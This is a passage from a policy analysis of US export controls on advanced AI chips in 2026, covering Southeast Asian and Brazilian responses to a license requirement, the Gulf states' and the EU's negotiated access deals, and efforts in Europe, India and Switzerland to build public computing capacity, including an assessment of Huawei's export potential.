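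After a summit of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in Manila, Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong told reporters that his government could help the United States check how companies in Singapore used AI chips (Tham, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, 2026). He said that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore were shipped on to other countries, and that Singapore could manage the effects of the rule (CNA, *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed*, 2026). This suggests that Singapore's own companies need relatively few of the chips. But these onward shipments also make it harder for US officials to follow chips to their final users, so his explanation may not have reassured them.

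On November 24, the United States added Megaspeed and six related companies to its trade blacklist. Wong, by then in Canberra, said Singapore was working with the United States on enforcement and was investigating whether Megaspeed had broken Singaporean law, according to Wong Pei Ting's *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026).

### Malaysia's conditions

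Malaysia's position on Megaspeed changed within days. On November 10, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said that Speedmatrix, the company's Malaysian subsidiary, was not under investigation because no one had supplied credible evidence or made a formal request. On November 13, his ministry denied having cleared the company and said it was checking with customs whether chips had left the country. By November 18, Malaysia was investigating the subsidiary, according to the Reuters report *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (AsiaOne, 2026).

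Johari told data centers that day to comply with the American rule. He planned to ask Washington to clarify how licensing would work and what services operators could provide to third parties. He also said Malaysia had still received no evidence of illegal reexports and asked to see shipping manifests, adding, "We cannot simply accuse." The next day, a deputy minister told parliament that Malaysia would review chip shipments with help from customs and other enforcement agencies (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

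After the blacklisting, the ministry had the investment authority advise data centers not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them services. BIS had placed three of the companies in Malaysia, but the ministry said one was an Indonesian subsidiary with no operations there (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*).

On December 1, Johari told parliament that Malaysia could not enforce the rule without knowing who was importing the chips, and had asked the United States for a list. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reported that Malaysia wanted to use the names to track shipments. The request was reasonable, since American exporters have these records. But Malaysia could also collect the information itself by requiring importers to register and data centers to identify their customers.

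Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament the same day that he had raised the issue with President Trump in Manila, and that Malaysia had also conveyed its position to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. According to The Straits Times, he said Malaysia would accept a condition that American companies export the chips they make there only to the United States. It would reject any condition that kept companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets.

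Anwar was thus talking mainly about chips made in Malaysia, while the rule mainly restricts shipments of advanced chips into the country. His remarks don't show how far he would accept limits on data centers that buy American chips to serve Chinese customers. Johari's instruction to comply is better evidence of how Malaysia will respond to such limits.

### Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil

Kirida Bhaopichitr, Thailand's vice minister for commerce, told CNBC on November 17 that the country was "prepared" for the rule. She said Thailand did not want to become a hub for moving American chips to China and would examine companies more closely, especially data centers. She also discussed the prospect of higher American tariffs, another issue between the two countries.

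Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it might affect their operations and investment. It made no public promise like Thailand's, but the raid on Megaspeed's subsidiary shows that Indonesia was already willing to help American investigators.

On November 17, the government of Brazilian President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva was assessing the rule's impact, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). Queiroz (2026) wrote in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio* that the rule might affect the federal government's purchase of a supercomputer and the private data centers that Brazil encourages through a program called Redata.

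### Stalled loans and projects at risk

Lenders reacted before BIS published the rule. Bankers told Teoh on November 13 that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centers had stopped, and that they expected delays of up to six months while they waited for clarity from Washington. YTL Power, whose parent is an Nvidia partner, had lost RM5.5 billion that week, an eighth of its market value. Investors were worried about how much business it did with Megaspeed, so the scandal may have caused more of that loss than the expected controls did.

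Samuel Tan, a property consultant quoted in Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026), said investors in Johor became more selective after the rule came out but did not leave. He thought projects would have trouble raising money if they depended heavily on Chinese customers or had no clear way to comply. A former manager of a Malaysian project said that up to half of the future capacity that operators in Southeast Asia had signed for "may not happen".

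The same manager gave a reason to treat that figure with caution: operators had reserved large amounts of electricity to lock in prices before they had customers, because the potential profit outweighed the penalty for leaving the power unused. Malaysia's 117 approved projects would need up to 23,500 megawatts, almost 17 times the country's present data center capacity. Companies might have dropped some of these plans even without the American rule.

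The rule may also cause little trouble for data centers with established customers and a wider range of services. Some in Malaysia mainly support social media and online shopping, and American owners can bring in chips without a country license. Serene Nah, who heads the Asia-Pacific business of the American operator Digital Realty, noted that the rule was still interim. Until BIS has decided a substantial number of applications, lenders cannot know how often it will refuse licenses or how long approval will take. If a project misses its opening date in early 2027, the cause might be a pending license, a delayed loan or demand that never existed.

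### A burden or a chance to win trust

Companies in the region immediately face more paperwork and greater risk. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) warned that the restrictions could expose weaknesses in an industry already facing doubts about its financing and returns. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported a need for clearer guidance and support. Small operators are likely to find compliance hardest because they have fewer lawyers. One Malaysian banker told Teoh that no lender would deal with a company once the United States had begun investigating it.

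Experts interviewed for CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* (2026) worried about the region's reputation but also saw a chance to toughen oversight. Johari similarly said the rule would give investors "clear direction". If authorities knew who was using the chips, banks and American suppliers could deal with local companies more confidently, and honest operators would no longer suffer for the conduct of others.

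Whether this works depends on how Washington responds. Better oversight would help Malaysian companies if it led BIS to approve applications faster or take countries off the list, but it would not by itself exempt them from the license requirement. Singapore's talks on trusted access are an early test because Singapore has offered the kind of checks that US officials say they need. The rules could still tighten again, since Wen reports that members of Congress wanted to add further export controls to the annual defense bill.

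### Why the tone differed from Europe's

European politicians complained in 2025 that the United States had treated loyal allies as second-class partners. In November 2026, Asian ministers mostly defended their countries' records and promised to prevent abuse.

Dependence on American investors explains some of this restraint, especially in Malaysia. In the first nine months of 2026, the United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor, with about RM60 billion. Google alone has a $15 billion project there. Anwar told parliament that Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries. The exemption for American companies also protects much of this investment, so Malaysia has less reason to oppose the rule.

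But dependence cannot be the whole explanation. Poland relied on the United States for its defense and still protested loudly. Singapore expected a manageable effect on its economy, yet was among the most cooperative of the five. Concern for its reputation as a trading hub seems to explain Singapore's response better than dependence does.

Poland and the Baltic states never received an official explanation for their exclusion, so they could present it as a mistake. But BIS accused the five countries of posing a high risk of diversion, while several of them were investigating Megaspeed. An angry protest might have looked like indifference to smuggling, and BIS had said it could penalize countries that tolerated evasion.

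Ties with China help explain Malaysia's position. Chinese investors contributed about RM38 billion in the same nine months, and Chinese customers use much of the country's computing capacity, so Malaysia has a strong interest in satisfying Washington about American chips without turning away Chinese companies. European governments did not face this choice in 2025, because the AI Diffusion Rule would have limited their own purchases whether or not they had Chinese customers.

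## Agreements that trade access for commitments

On November 23, 2026, a week after BIS announced its license requirement for Southeast Asia and Brazil, the Commerce Department promised to let Qatar import up to 300,000 advanced chips. Qatar had negotiated for the chips, as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia had done in 2025. In such agreements, a partner offers to invest, adopt security measures or distance itself from Chinese suppliers, and the United States allows named companies to buy chips. The European Union has made a looser commitment of this kind. More than 20 countries support Pax Silica, an American supply chain initiative that does not promise its members chips.

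### From government assurances to chips in a data center

The Emirati agreement has gone through more stages than the others. It began on May 15, 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi and the two governments announced a framework for cooperation and a campus with 5 gigawatts of data center capacity. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the UAE committed to preventing diversion. Both governments would strengthen "know your customer" checks, in which a data center operator verifies who is using its machines. They reserved the computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers.

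The framework did not release any chips, because officials first had to turn its promises into license conditions. A month later, they had not decided what security to require or how to enforce the agreement, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*. They had a precedent in the $1.5 billion partnership that G42 and Microsoft announced in April 2024, which came with binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls and data protection, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

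BIS then licensed individual companies, starting with American ones. In September 2025 it allowed Microsoft to ship more than 60,000 Nvidia chips to the UAE under safeguards that the company called "stringent" (Associated Press, *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE*, 2025). In the autumn it approved several billion dollars' worth of chips under the new framework, after months of reported delays (Middle East AI News, *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales*). This round included none for G42, according to a Bloomberg report cited by PC Gamer.

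G42 had to wait for approval until November 19, six months after the framework. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, then among Nvidia's most powerful processors. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements, and BIS said it would monitor their compliance.

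BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE to watch trade in sensitive goods. G42 is also testing a system that tracks the work done on its chips and shows American officials in real time who is using them. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised the system as a voluntary step. Such a system can show which customer is using a chip, but not whether that customer is a front for someone else, so it still depends on good identity checks.

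In July 2026, BIS went further and removed the license requirement for certain buyers in the UAE. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lists the country's government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Other companies can apply to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. Everyone else in the UAE still needs a license, including state-owned companies that are not on the list.

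G42 and Core42 have only temporary approval, which expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If they have not become US companies by then, they will have to apply to keep it. If they do become US companies, the UAE's leading AI company will have become less Emirati as part of the country's effort to secure chips for it.

### What the Gulf states and Europe gave and received

The UAE offered the most. It pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, and in July 2026 it reaffirmed a promise to match its own data center projects with investment in American ones, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). G42 had cut ties with Huawei before the 2025 agreement. In return, the two governments reportedly discussed exports of 500,000 chips a year until 2027, with a fifth going to G42 and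 most of the rest to American operators. G42's first license covered about a third of its expected share for a year.

Deliveries came slowly, and the Emirati ambassador confirmed the first batch only in May 2026, a year after the framework. The campus's first large project is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI and other companies. UAE Preferred, which promotes the country's economic ties with the United States, expected the first 200 megawatts in the third quarter of 2026. On November 23, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) still listed the site as under construction, though part of such a site can run before the rest is finished. Epoch AI projects that the site will hold the equivalent of about 2 million H100s in early 2028, at a cost of $37.9 billion. G42 would probably own the chips and OpenAI would use them.

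Saudi Arabia raised its investment pledge from $600 billion to nearly $1 trillion during the crown prince's visit to Washington in November 2025, according to the House Republican Policy Committee. The two governments also signed a memorandum on AI. AGSI, a research institute focused on the Gulf, reports that the White House said the memorandum would give the kingdom American systems while "protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence".

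Humain received its license that week and its first shipment by the end of December, according to Arabian Business. The company had announced plans for 600,000 chips over three years, some of them in the United States, so the license covered less than 6 percent of the total. Middle East AI News describes Humain's working cluster, which serves the Saudi commerce ministry, as a small fraction of what the company intends to build. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Humain and Nvidia announced a further program of about 27,000 chips in October 2026, with large-scale installation from mid-2027. The 2025 license would cover that number, but the full plan would need many more approvals.

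Qatar's agreement is the most recent and licenses the most chips. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) reports that the agreement allots up to 100,000 chips to Qai, the state AI company, and up to 200,000 to American-operated data centers in Qatar. Qatar accepted rules on physical security, remote access and customer checks. The department linked the agreement to an economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion, which Trump and Qatar agreed to in May 2025. BIS will authorize the exports through 2028, so the terms have not yet been tested in actual deliveries.

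In August 2025, the European Union and the United States issued a joint statement on a trade deal that capped most American tariffs on European goods at 15 percent. The EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centers and planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones. The United States said it would try to make exports easier once those requirements were in place. The statement did not specify who would buy the chips or by when.

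The EU's pledge to buy $40 billion of American chips is slightly more than the projected cost of Stargate UAE alone. Private companies and publicly funded computing centers, rather than the EU's institutions, would have to place most of the orders, and many would have bought American chips anyway. As of December 2026, EU members face no country-wide license requirement, so the EU has the access it wanted, but it would be hard to show that the pledge secured it.

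| Partner | Money | Security and Chinese suppliers | US promise | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | $1.4 trillion in investment | Customer checks, monitoring; G42 had already removed Huawei equipment | Reportedly 500,000 chips a year, a fifth for G42 | First chips delivered by May 2026; some buyers license-free since July |
| Saudi Arabia | Nearly $1 trillion in investment | Security and reporting duties for Humain | Up to 35,000 GB300s for Humain | First chips delivered in December 2025; small cluster running |
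| Qatar | Economic partnership of $1.2 trillion | Physical and remote access rules, customer checks | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 | Agreement announced on November 23 |
| European Union | $40 billion in chip purchases | Standards in line with American ones | Easier exports once standards are in place | No country-wide license requirement |

The Gulf states have obtained far more computing power than the AI Diffusion Rule's default cap would have allowed buyers without special approval. Even if Qatar's chips were no more powerful than H100s, Qai's share alone would be twice the default cap, and the whole agreement would be six times the cap. But both states will host much more computing power than they control, because American companies will operate two-thirds of Qatar's chips, and the plan for the UAE reserved about four-fifths for American operators.

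### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a State Department initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from critical minerals to finished chips. Governments join by signing a declaration. Qatar signed on January 12, 2026, according to its Ministry of Commerce and Industry's *Qatar and the United States Sign the “Pax Silica” Declaration* (2026), and the UAE followed two days later. Other members include Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Australia, Singapore and Israel. Argentina, Germany and the Netherlands joined in June, and the number of supporters passed 20, according to IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026).

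At the June summit, American officials presented a training program with Stanford University and a platform for moving AI supply chain products between members. They also committed $50 million in foreign assistance, less than 1/700 of the projected cost of Stargate UAE.

In November, the United States and nine partners also signed the San Francisco Declaration, which concerns the protection of sensitive technology. The partners are Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom, according to Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). The declaration provides for five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

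Singapore's experience shows that membership in Pax Silica offers little protection. News of the declaration appeared on November 16, the day BIS announced that chips for Singapore would need a license. Qatar, another signatory, obtained its chips a week later through a separate agreement. Membership may help a government make its case in Washington, but so far access has come from bilateral agreements.

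### The American AI Exports Program

The American AI Exports Program follows a July 2025 executive order that called for exports of "full-stack" packages of chips, data storage, AI models, cybersecurity and applications. On March 16, 2026, the Commerce Department's trade promotion agency asked groups of companies to propose such packages within 90 days of April 1. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes two kinds of group. A pre-set consortium covers every layer and keeps a standard offer ready for customers around the world. An on-demand consortium forms for one deal and supplies only the layers it requires, which lets smaller companies take part.

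The Secretary of Commerce selects the consortia after consulting other departments, including State and Energy. A ministry with few technical staff could find it much simpler to buy one approved package than to negotiate with a dozen suppliers. The package would also tie the ministry to American products at every layer, which would make any one of them expensive to replace later. The executive order did not exempt the packages from export controls, so a buyer in Malaysia could still need a license for the chips inside.

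### Security conditions or bargaining leverage

American officials have defended limits on partners' access as a way to stop diversion, so each condition can be judged by whether it makes a Chinese buyer less likely to obtain the chips or use them remotely. Customer checks, reporting and inspections clearly could reduce that risk. Removing Huawei equipment may also help, since it lowers the risk of a supplier with ties to China gaining access to the data center.

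The investment demand in the withdrawn draft of February 2026 is much harder to defend on these grounds. Fudan University says projects of more than 200,000 chips would have needed both security assurances from the host government and "matching investment" in American AI, whereas Reuters had described investment and security guarantees as alternatives. If Reuters was right, a rich buyer could have invested instead of giving guarantees, which would have done nothing to prevent diversion. Under Fudan's account, the investment would have been required on top of the safeguards without further reducing the risk of diversion.

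Officials could reply that security also means keeping the largest clusters in the United States. The July 2026 rule for the UAE requires that access not compromise "U.S. digital infrastructure buildout", and matching investment would pay for data centers at home while others are built abroad. But the AI Diffusion Rule had the same aim and required no money from foreign governments. It instead limited the share of computing power that American companies could place overseas. An investor with large assets in the United States would also have more to lose by breaking its promises, but this would add only a little to Washington's existing ability to punish a breach by stopping further shipments.

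Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, said the draft could help keep the technology from spreading. But he objected to its worldwide scope, which suggested to him that the administration wanted it for "negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security". A White House official told Axios that the draft did not reflect what Trump had said about export controls.

Fudan University's analysis, published on March 24, takes Khan's suspicion further. It argues that Washington is turning chips from goods into something it can trade for political and economic alignment. Inspectors would enter foreign data centers, buyers would disclose their customers and business plans, and the richest would send capital to the United States. Data centers in Europe or Southeast Asia would come to resemble American "enclaves". One example in the analysis is Nscale, a British company that planned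 to supply Microsoft with 200,000 GB300s and would have needed to open every European site to American scrutiny. The analysis treats the American AI Exports Program as a separate initiative that ran in parallel with the draft. It argues that the program lets Washington influence where computing capacity goes by choosing a small group of suppliers instead of reviewing every project.

Later events support parts of this reading. Qatar's agreement gives most of the chips to American operators, and G42 has agreed to let American officials monitor its clusters. But much of the analysis relies on leaked terms that never became law. It also groups the removal of Huawei equipment with the chip approvals and investment pledge of 2025, although the Carnegie Endowment had described the removal as complete in January of that year. That earlier bargain involved no investment demand on this scale, so bargaining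 with the UAE over security came before bargaining over investment.

Americans who view the Gulf agreements more favorably also regard them as diplomacy. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls the approach "Compute Diplomacy" and describes the November 2025 licenses as a precedent for later ones.

The UAE's improved status in July 2026 was partly a reward for matters unrelated to chips. BIS cited the UAE's role as a defense partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, noted that the UAE became the only country in its new group that is outside the multilateral regimes through which governments coordinate export controls. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the Emirati royal behind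 G42 had bought 49 percent of a Trump cryptocurrency company, and cited reported concerns about diversion to China. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the change would end debate within the administration over licenses for companies like G42. That would speed up shipments but also give a skeptical department fewer chances to object.

The agreements therefore combine real safeguards with demands that serve other American interests. The safeguards could be agreed without the investment, as they largely were in the 2024 arrangement with G42, so the demand for money is best understood as the United States using its control over access as leverage.

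### Who could afford such terms

The UAE's pledge is more than twice its annual economic output, and Qatar's economic partnership is worth more than five times Qatar's annual output. Neither country is likely to spend all of that money soon, but a substantial down payment is believable because both have large state investment funds, which few other second-tier countries have.

A dollar-for-dollar match would double the capital a project needs. For a data center like Stargate UAE, the partner would have to raise about $76 billion instead of $38 billion. Much of the money behind Malaysia's data centers comes from foreign companies, and the government cannot direct it to projects in the United States. Poland and Brazil have larger economies than the UAE, but they lack comparable state funds and would have to justify such spending to voters.

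Some governments have other things to offer. The UAE supported a military operation, Israel was ready to tighten its own export controls, and Singapore has offered to help check how companies use chips. On November 30, Nvidia said its partners planned to use more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel by 2030, according to Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). This business plan is not evidence that Israel's concessions earned it access.

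The Gulf cases show that a country subject to a license requirement can negotiate large shipments and, in the UAE's case, an exemption for some buyers, but not that a smaller or poorer state could do the same. All three Gulf states have money, energy and close military ties to Washington, so it is impossible to tell which mattered most. Governments that sought such deals and failed may also have left no public record.

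Even the successful states have no guarantee that the terms will last. American officials called their commitments to the UAE "ironclad" at a working group meeting in March 2026, but they tied continued access to proof of security compliance, according to Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*. UAE Preferred's *US-UAE AI Acceleration Working Group Deepens ‘Ironclad’ Partnership* (2026) reported that the two sides also discussed how to make licensing more predictable, which suggests that licensing was not predictable enough ten months after the framework.

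Poorer countries would seldom have faced the investment demand, because few of them could buy 200,000 chips. They first need money for a modest cluster, a reliable electricity supply, and officials who can negotiate with Washington and supervise a data center. The executive order behind the American AI Exports Program called for federal loans and guarantees to support exports, which could help pay for the cluster, but borrowers may still be repaying the loans after the chips are out of date.

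## Building capacity at home and buying from other suppliers

The European Union, India and Switzerland were all paying for public AI computing before the United States announced its country caps in January 2025. Their machines give local users more computing power, but they run almost entirely on American processors, so the owners are still subject to US export law. Other suppliers have offered few alternatives so far. Huawei makes too few chips to export many, and the EU's best-known processor project is not meant for training AI models.

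### Europe's AI Factories

AI Factories are public supercomputers suited to AI, with staff who help companies and researchers use them. The EU sets them up through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), which buys supercomputers together with participating states. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists 19 AI Factories and 13 "antennas", smaller centers that give users remote access to a factory. The program has mobilized €2.6 billion and includes 15 new supercomputers and one major upgrade. EuroHPC JU expects it to increase Europe's AI computing capacity fivefold.

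The largest AI Factories should each have about 25,000 advanced processors. JUPITER, in Jülich, Germany, is already close to that size. It uses Nvidia AI processors, as do Leonardo in Italy and MareNostrum 5 in Spain, while LUMI in Finland uses AMD's. European centers can therefore bargain with two suppliers, but both are American, and a US license requirement would cover them both.

The EU changed EuroHPC JU's founding law in June 2024 to allow AI Factories, seven months before the United States announced the caps, so the caps cannot explain why the program exists. The first seven proposals had arrived by November, according to EUbusiness' *EU artificial intelligence factories set for 2025* (2024), and EuroHPC JU accepted seven in December.

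It chose the other 12 in March and October 2025, so the caps could have influenced who applied. EU members that the caps would have covered hosted two of the first seven AI Factories (Greece and Luxembourg) and eight of the next 12, including two in Poland. That increase could be a reaction to the caps, but a simpler explanation is that countries with large computing centers, such as Finland, Italy and Spain, were ready to apply first, and later rounds gave the others time to prepare.

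### Gigafactories and the timing of the caps

The timing of the AI gigafactories is more suggestive. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced funding for them in February 2025, and the Commission published its plan on April 9, both during the four months when the caps were pending.

The EU gave the gigafactories a legal basis in January 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026) states that the best AI Factories can develop mainly "middle-range AI models" and that larger models need sites at least three to four times as big. It cites strategic autonomy and global competition, and presents the new sites as the next step after the AI Factories of 2024. It does not mention American chip limits, but this is only weak evidence that they played no part, since legislators may avoid naming an ally as the problem. But Europe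 also had a competitive reason to build, because OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a $500 billion data center plan for the United States, in January 2025.

Interest in building AI gigafactories in Europe continued after BIS dropped the caps. By June 20, 2025, five weeks later, companies and other groups had submitted 76 expressions of interest covering 60 sites in 16 countries, according to the European Commission's *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories* (2025). The timing alone does not show whether the caps had mattered little to these investors or whether their fear of losing access outlasted the policy, as theory predicts it can.

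Two parts of the July 2026 tender show concern about access more clearly. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) requires operators to keep data on their activities beyond the reach of foreign legal demands, and includes "export restrictions" and "technology restrictions" among its examples. The Commission also signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to give the sites "seamless access to necessary hardware", according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe’s computing capacity*, which reproduces the launch announcement. The letters followed the trade deal in which the EU pledged to buy $40 billion of American chips. Europe's most direct response to the risk of losing American chips was therefore to seek a larger supply of them, but the chipmakers' letters offer limited protection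 because only the US government can issue an export license.

### What the gigafactories will contain

The tender provides for up to four medium-sized and three large sites, each built in two phases.

| | Medium site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum capacity in phase 1 | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
| Minimum capacity in phase 2 | 75,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
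| EU money in phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money in phase 2, at most | €400 million | €800 million |

The tender requires fewer chips than news reports suggest, because it counts them in H100-equivalents. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) describes at least 100,000 cutting-edge chips at each site. By Epoch AI's estimates, the average chip that Nvidia will make in 2026 is worth about 3.9 H100s. A large site could therefore meet the final requirement with about 26,000 new chips, and a medium one with about 19,000.

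Under the 2025 default country cap, a medium site in Poland could have opened with its phase 1 chips but would have needed special approval to expand to phase 2.

Each site will cost at least €4–5 billion, and private investors have to pay for construction. The EU promises to buy computing time for five years once a site opens, worth up to 17 percent of the cost of the site's computing equipment. Member states must at least match that amount. The promise gives investors a reliable first customer, but most of the EU's money is uncertain. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that the EU has committed €1 billion, while the other €4 billion depends on a budget it has yet to adopt.

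National budgets have also caused a delay. Bids for all sites were due on November 12, 2026. The deadline moved to December 3 for the large sites, and EuroHPC JU extended it to February 4, 2027, for the medium ones to give governments time to approve their contributions. Winners will have up to 18 months to open after they sign a contract. A consortium that signs in mid-2027 could therefore open as late as the end of 2028, even if it has no trouble obtaining American chips.

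The requirements for the sites are stricter about European management than about European equipment. A company controlled from within the EU must lead each consortium, and European staff must run the core systems. Bidders are expected to have a European software system working within four years of opening. They are encouraged, but not required, to use European chips by phase 2 if they judge the chips mature enough.

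Open Future objects that operators may fill the sites by signing up global cloud companies as their main clients, and the services those clients sell are exempt from the sovereignty conditions. It sees a contradiction here, because the most likely clients are the American companies whose dominance the program is supposed to reduce. This objection is serious for the early years, when a site may have few other large customers. But the operator would still own the machines and could rent them to European users when those contracts ended, which a country that hosts an American-owned data center cannot do.

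### India's shared pool and Switzerland's Alps

India pays private companies to share their chips instead of building state data centers. Its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years and a target of at least 10,000 processors. Cloud companies offer their chips through a national portal, and the government covers up to 40 percent of the cost for approved start-ups, researchers and public bodies. Users pay around 65 rupees an hour, less than one US dollar.

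India invited cloud companies to take part in August 2024, months before Washington announced the caps, so the original pool was not a response to them either. On January 30, 2025, 17 days after the announcement, the government said it had secured 18,693 processors. The pool grew to about 34,000 by the end of May and 38,000 by late 2025. Fear of new limits might have contributed to this later growth, but cheap computing was popular with Indian developers in any case, and India kept expanding the pool after BIS dropped the caps.

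Most of the chips come from Nvidia, and the rest mainly from AMD, Intel, Google and Amazon. If BIS had licensed all 38,000 under the 2025 cap and each had matched an H100 in computing power, they would have used three-quarters of India's allowance. Private Indian companies would have had to compete for the remaining quarter. The program thus increased India's need for American goodwill, at least in the short run.

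Switzerland has taken the more traditional approach of building a single public supercomputer. Alps, in Lugano, opened in September 2024 with 10,752 Nvidia processors, each about as powerful as an H100. The Swiss national computing center had announced it in 2021, long before anyone proposed to cap Swiss chip imports.

Alps also shows what a small country can do with a moderate number of chips. Two Swiss universities and the computing center used it to train Apertus, a language model with 70 billion weights, and released the model for anyone to download in September 2025. Its training data contained 15 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so Apertus required about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a sixteenth of the 10²⁶ operations at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's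 weights. Switzerland could study and adapt such a model without foreign permission, but it was still far from being able to train a leading one.

### Malaysia's Huawei announcement

A country that wants to avoid American licenses altogether would most likely turn to Huawei's Ascend AI chips. In May 2025, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would deploy Ascend chips nationally, with 3,000 units in place by 2026. Her office withdrew the remarks a day later without explanation. The trade ministry then said that the project was private and that the government had neither developed nor endorsed it.

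The announcement came a week after BIS dropped the country caps. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, treated it as proof that the administration had acted just in time. But the project was small. If its 3,000 chips matched the average performance of those Huawei produced in 2026, their combined computing power would have equaled about 1,760 Nvidia H100s. A single Malaysian company could have imported roughly that much computing power from Nvidia each year without a license under the rule that Sacks opposed.

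On the day it dropped the caps, BIS had also warned companies that using certain Huawei Ascend chips could violate US export controls, since Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology. A Malaysian operator that bought them might have endangered its supplies from Nvidia. The retraction is consistent with that concern, but no official explanation was given, and it could equally have been meant to correct a minister who had spoken too soon.

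### How much Huawei could export

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker on average. In total computing power, Huawei's output equals about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million.

Chinese companies want far more chips than Huawei can supply, and exports would leave fewer for them. If Beijing still let Huawei export a tenth of its 2026 output, those 88,000 H100-equivalents would fill one medium-sized European gigafactory but not a large one.

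China could find it even harder to spare AI chips for export. These chips need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep up with the processor. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before the United States restricted their sale in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei also used smuggled memory equal to ten times the Chinese-made supply, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's in 2028.

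Huawei's chips are also behind Nvidia's in quality. According to Epoch AI, the Ascend 950, Huawei's 2026 flagship, performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's largest known AI site, a data center in Inner Mongolia, has the capacity of 81,000 H100s. It projects that the site will reach 141,000 in early 2028, at a total cost of $13.3 billion and with 351 megawatts of power for its computers. That is about $94,000 and 2.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about $19,000 and half a kilowatt in Epoch AI's projections for Stargate UAE at the same date. A partner that built with Huawei's chips on these terms would spend about five times as much money and use about five times as much electricity for the same theoretical computing power. These are estimates from satellite images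 and company statements, but even a large error would leave a wide gap.

Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's for running finished models. When a chatbot writes an answer, the processor often waits for data from memory, so memory speed can matter more than arithmetic speed. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for the version of the Ascend 950 with faster memory and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the two offer the same memory speed per dollar. A ministry that only wanted to run a freely available model for its own staff might therefore find Huawei's chips adequate, if it could get them.

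### Why programs written for Nvidia are hard to move

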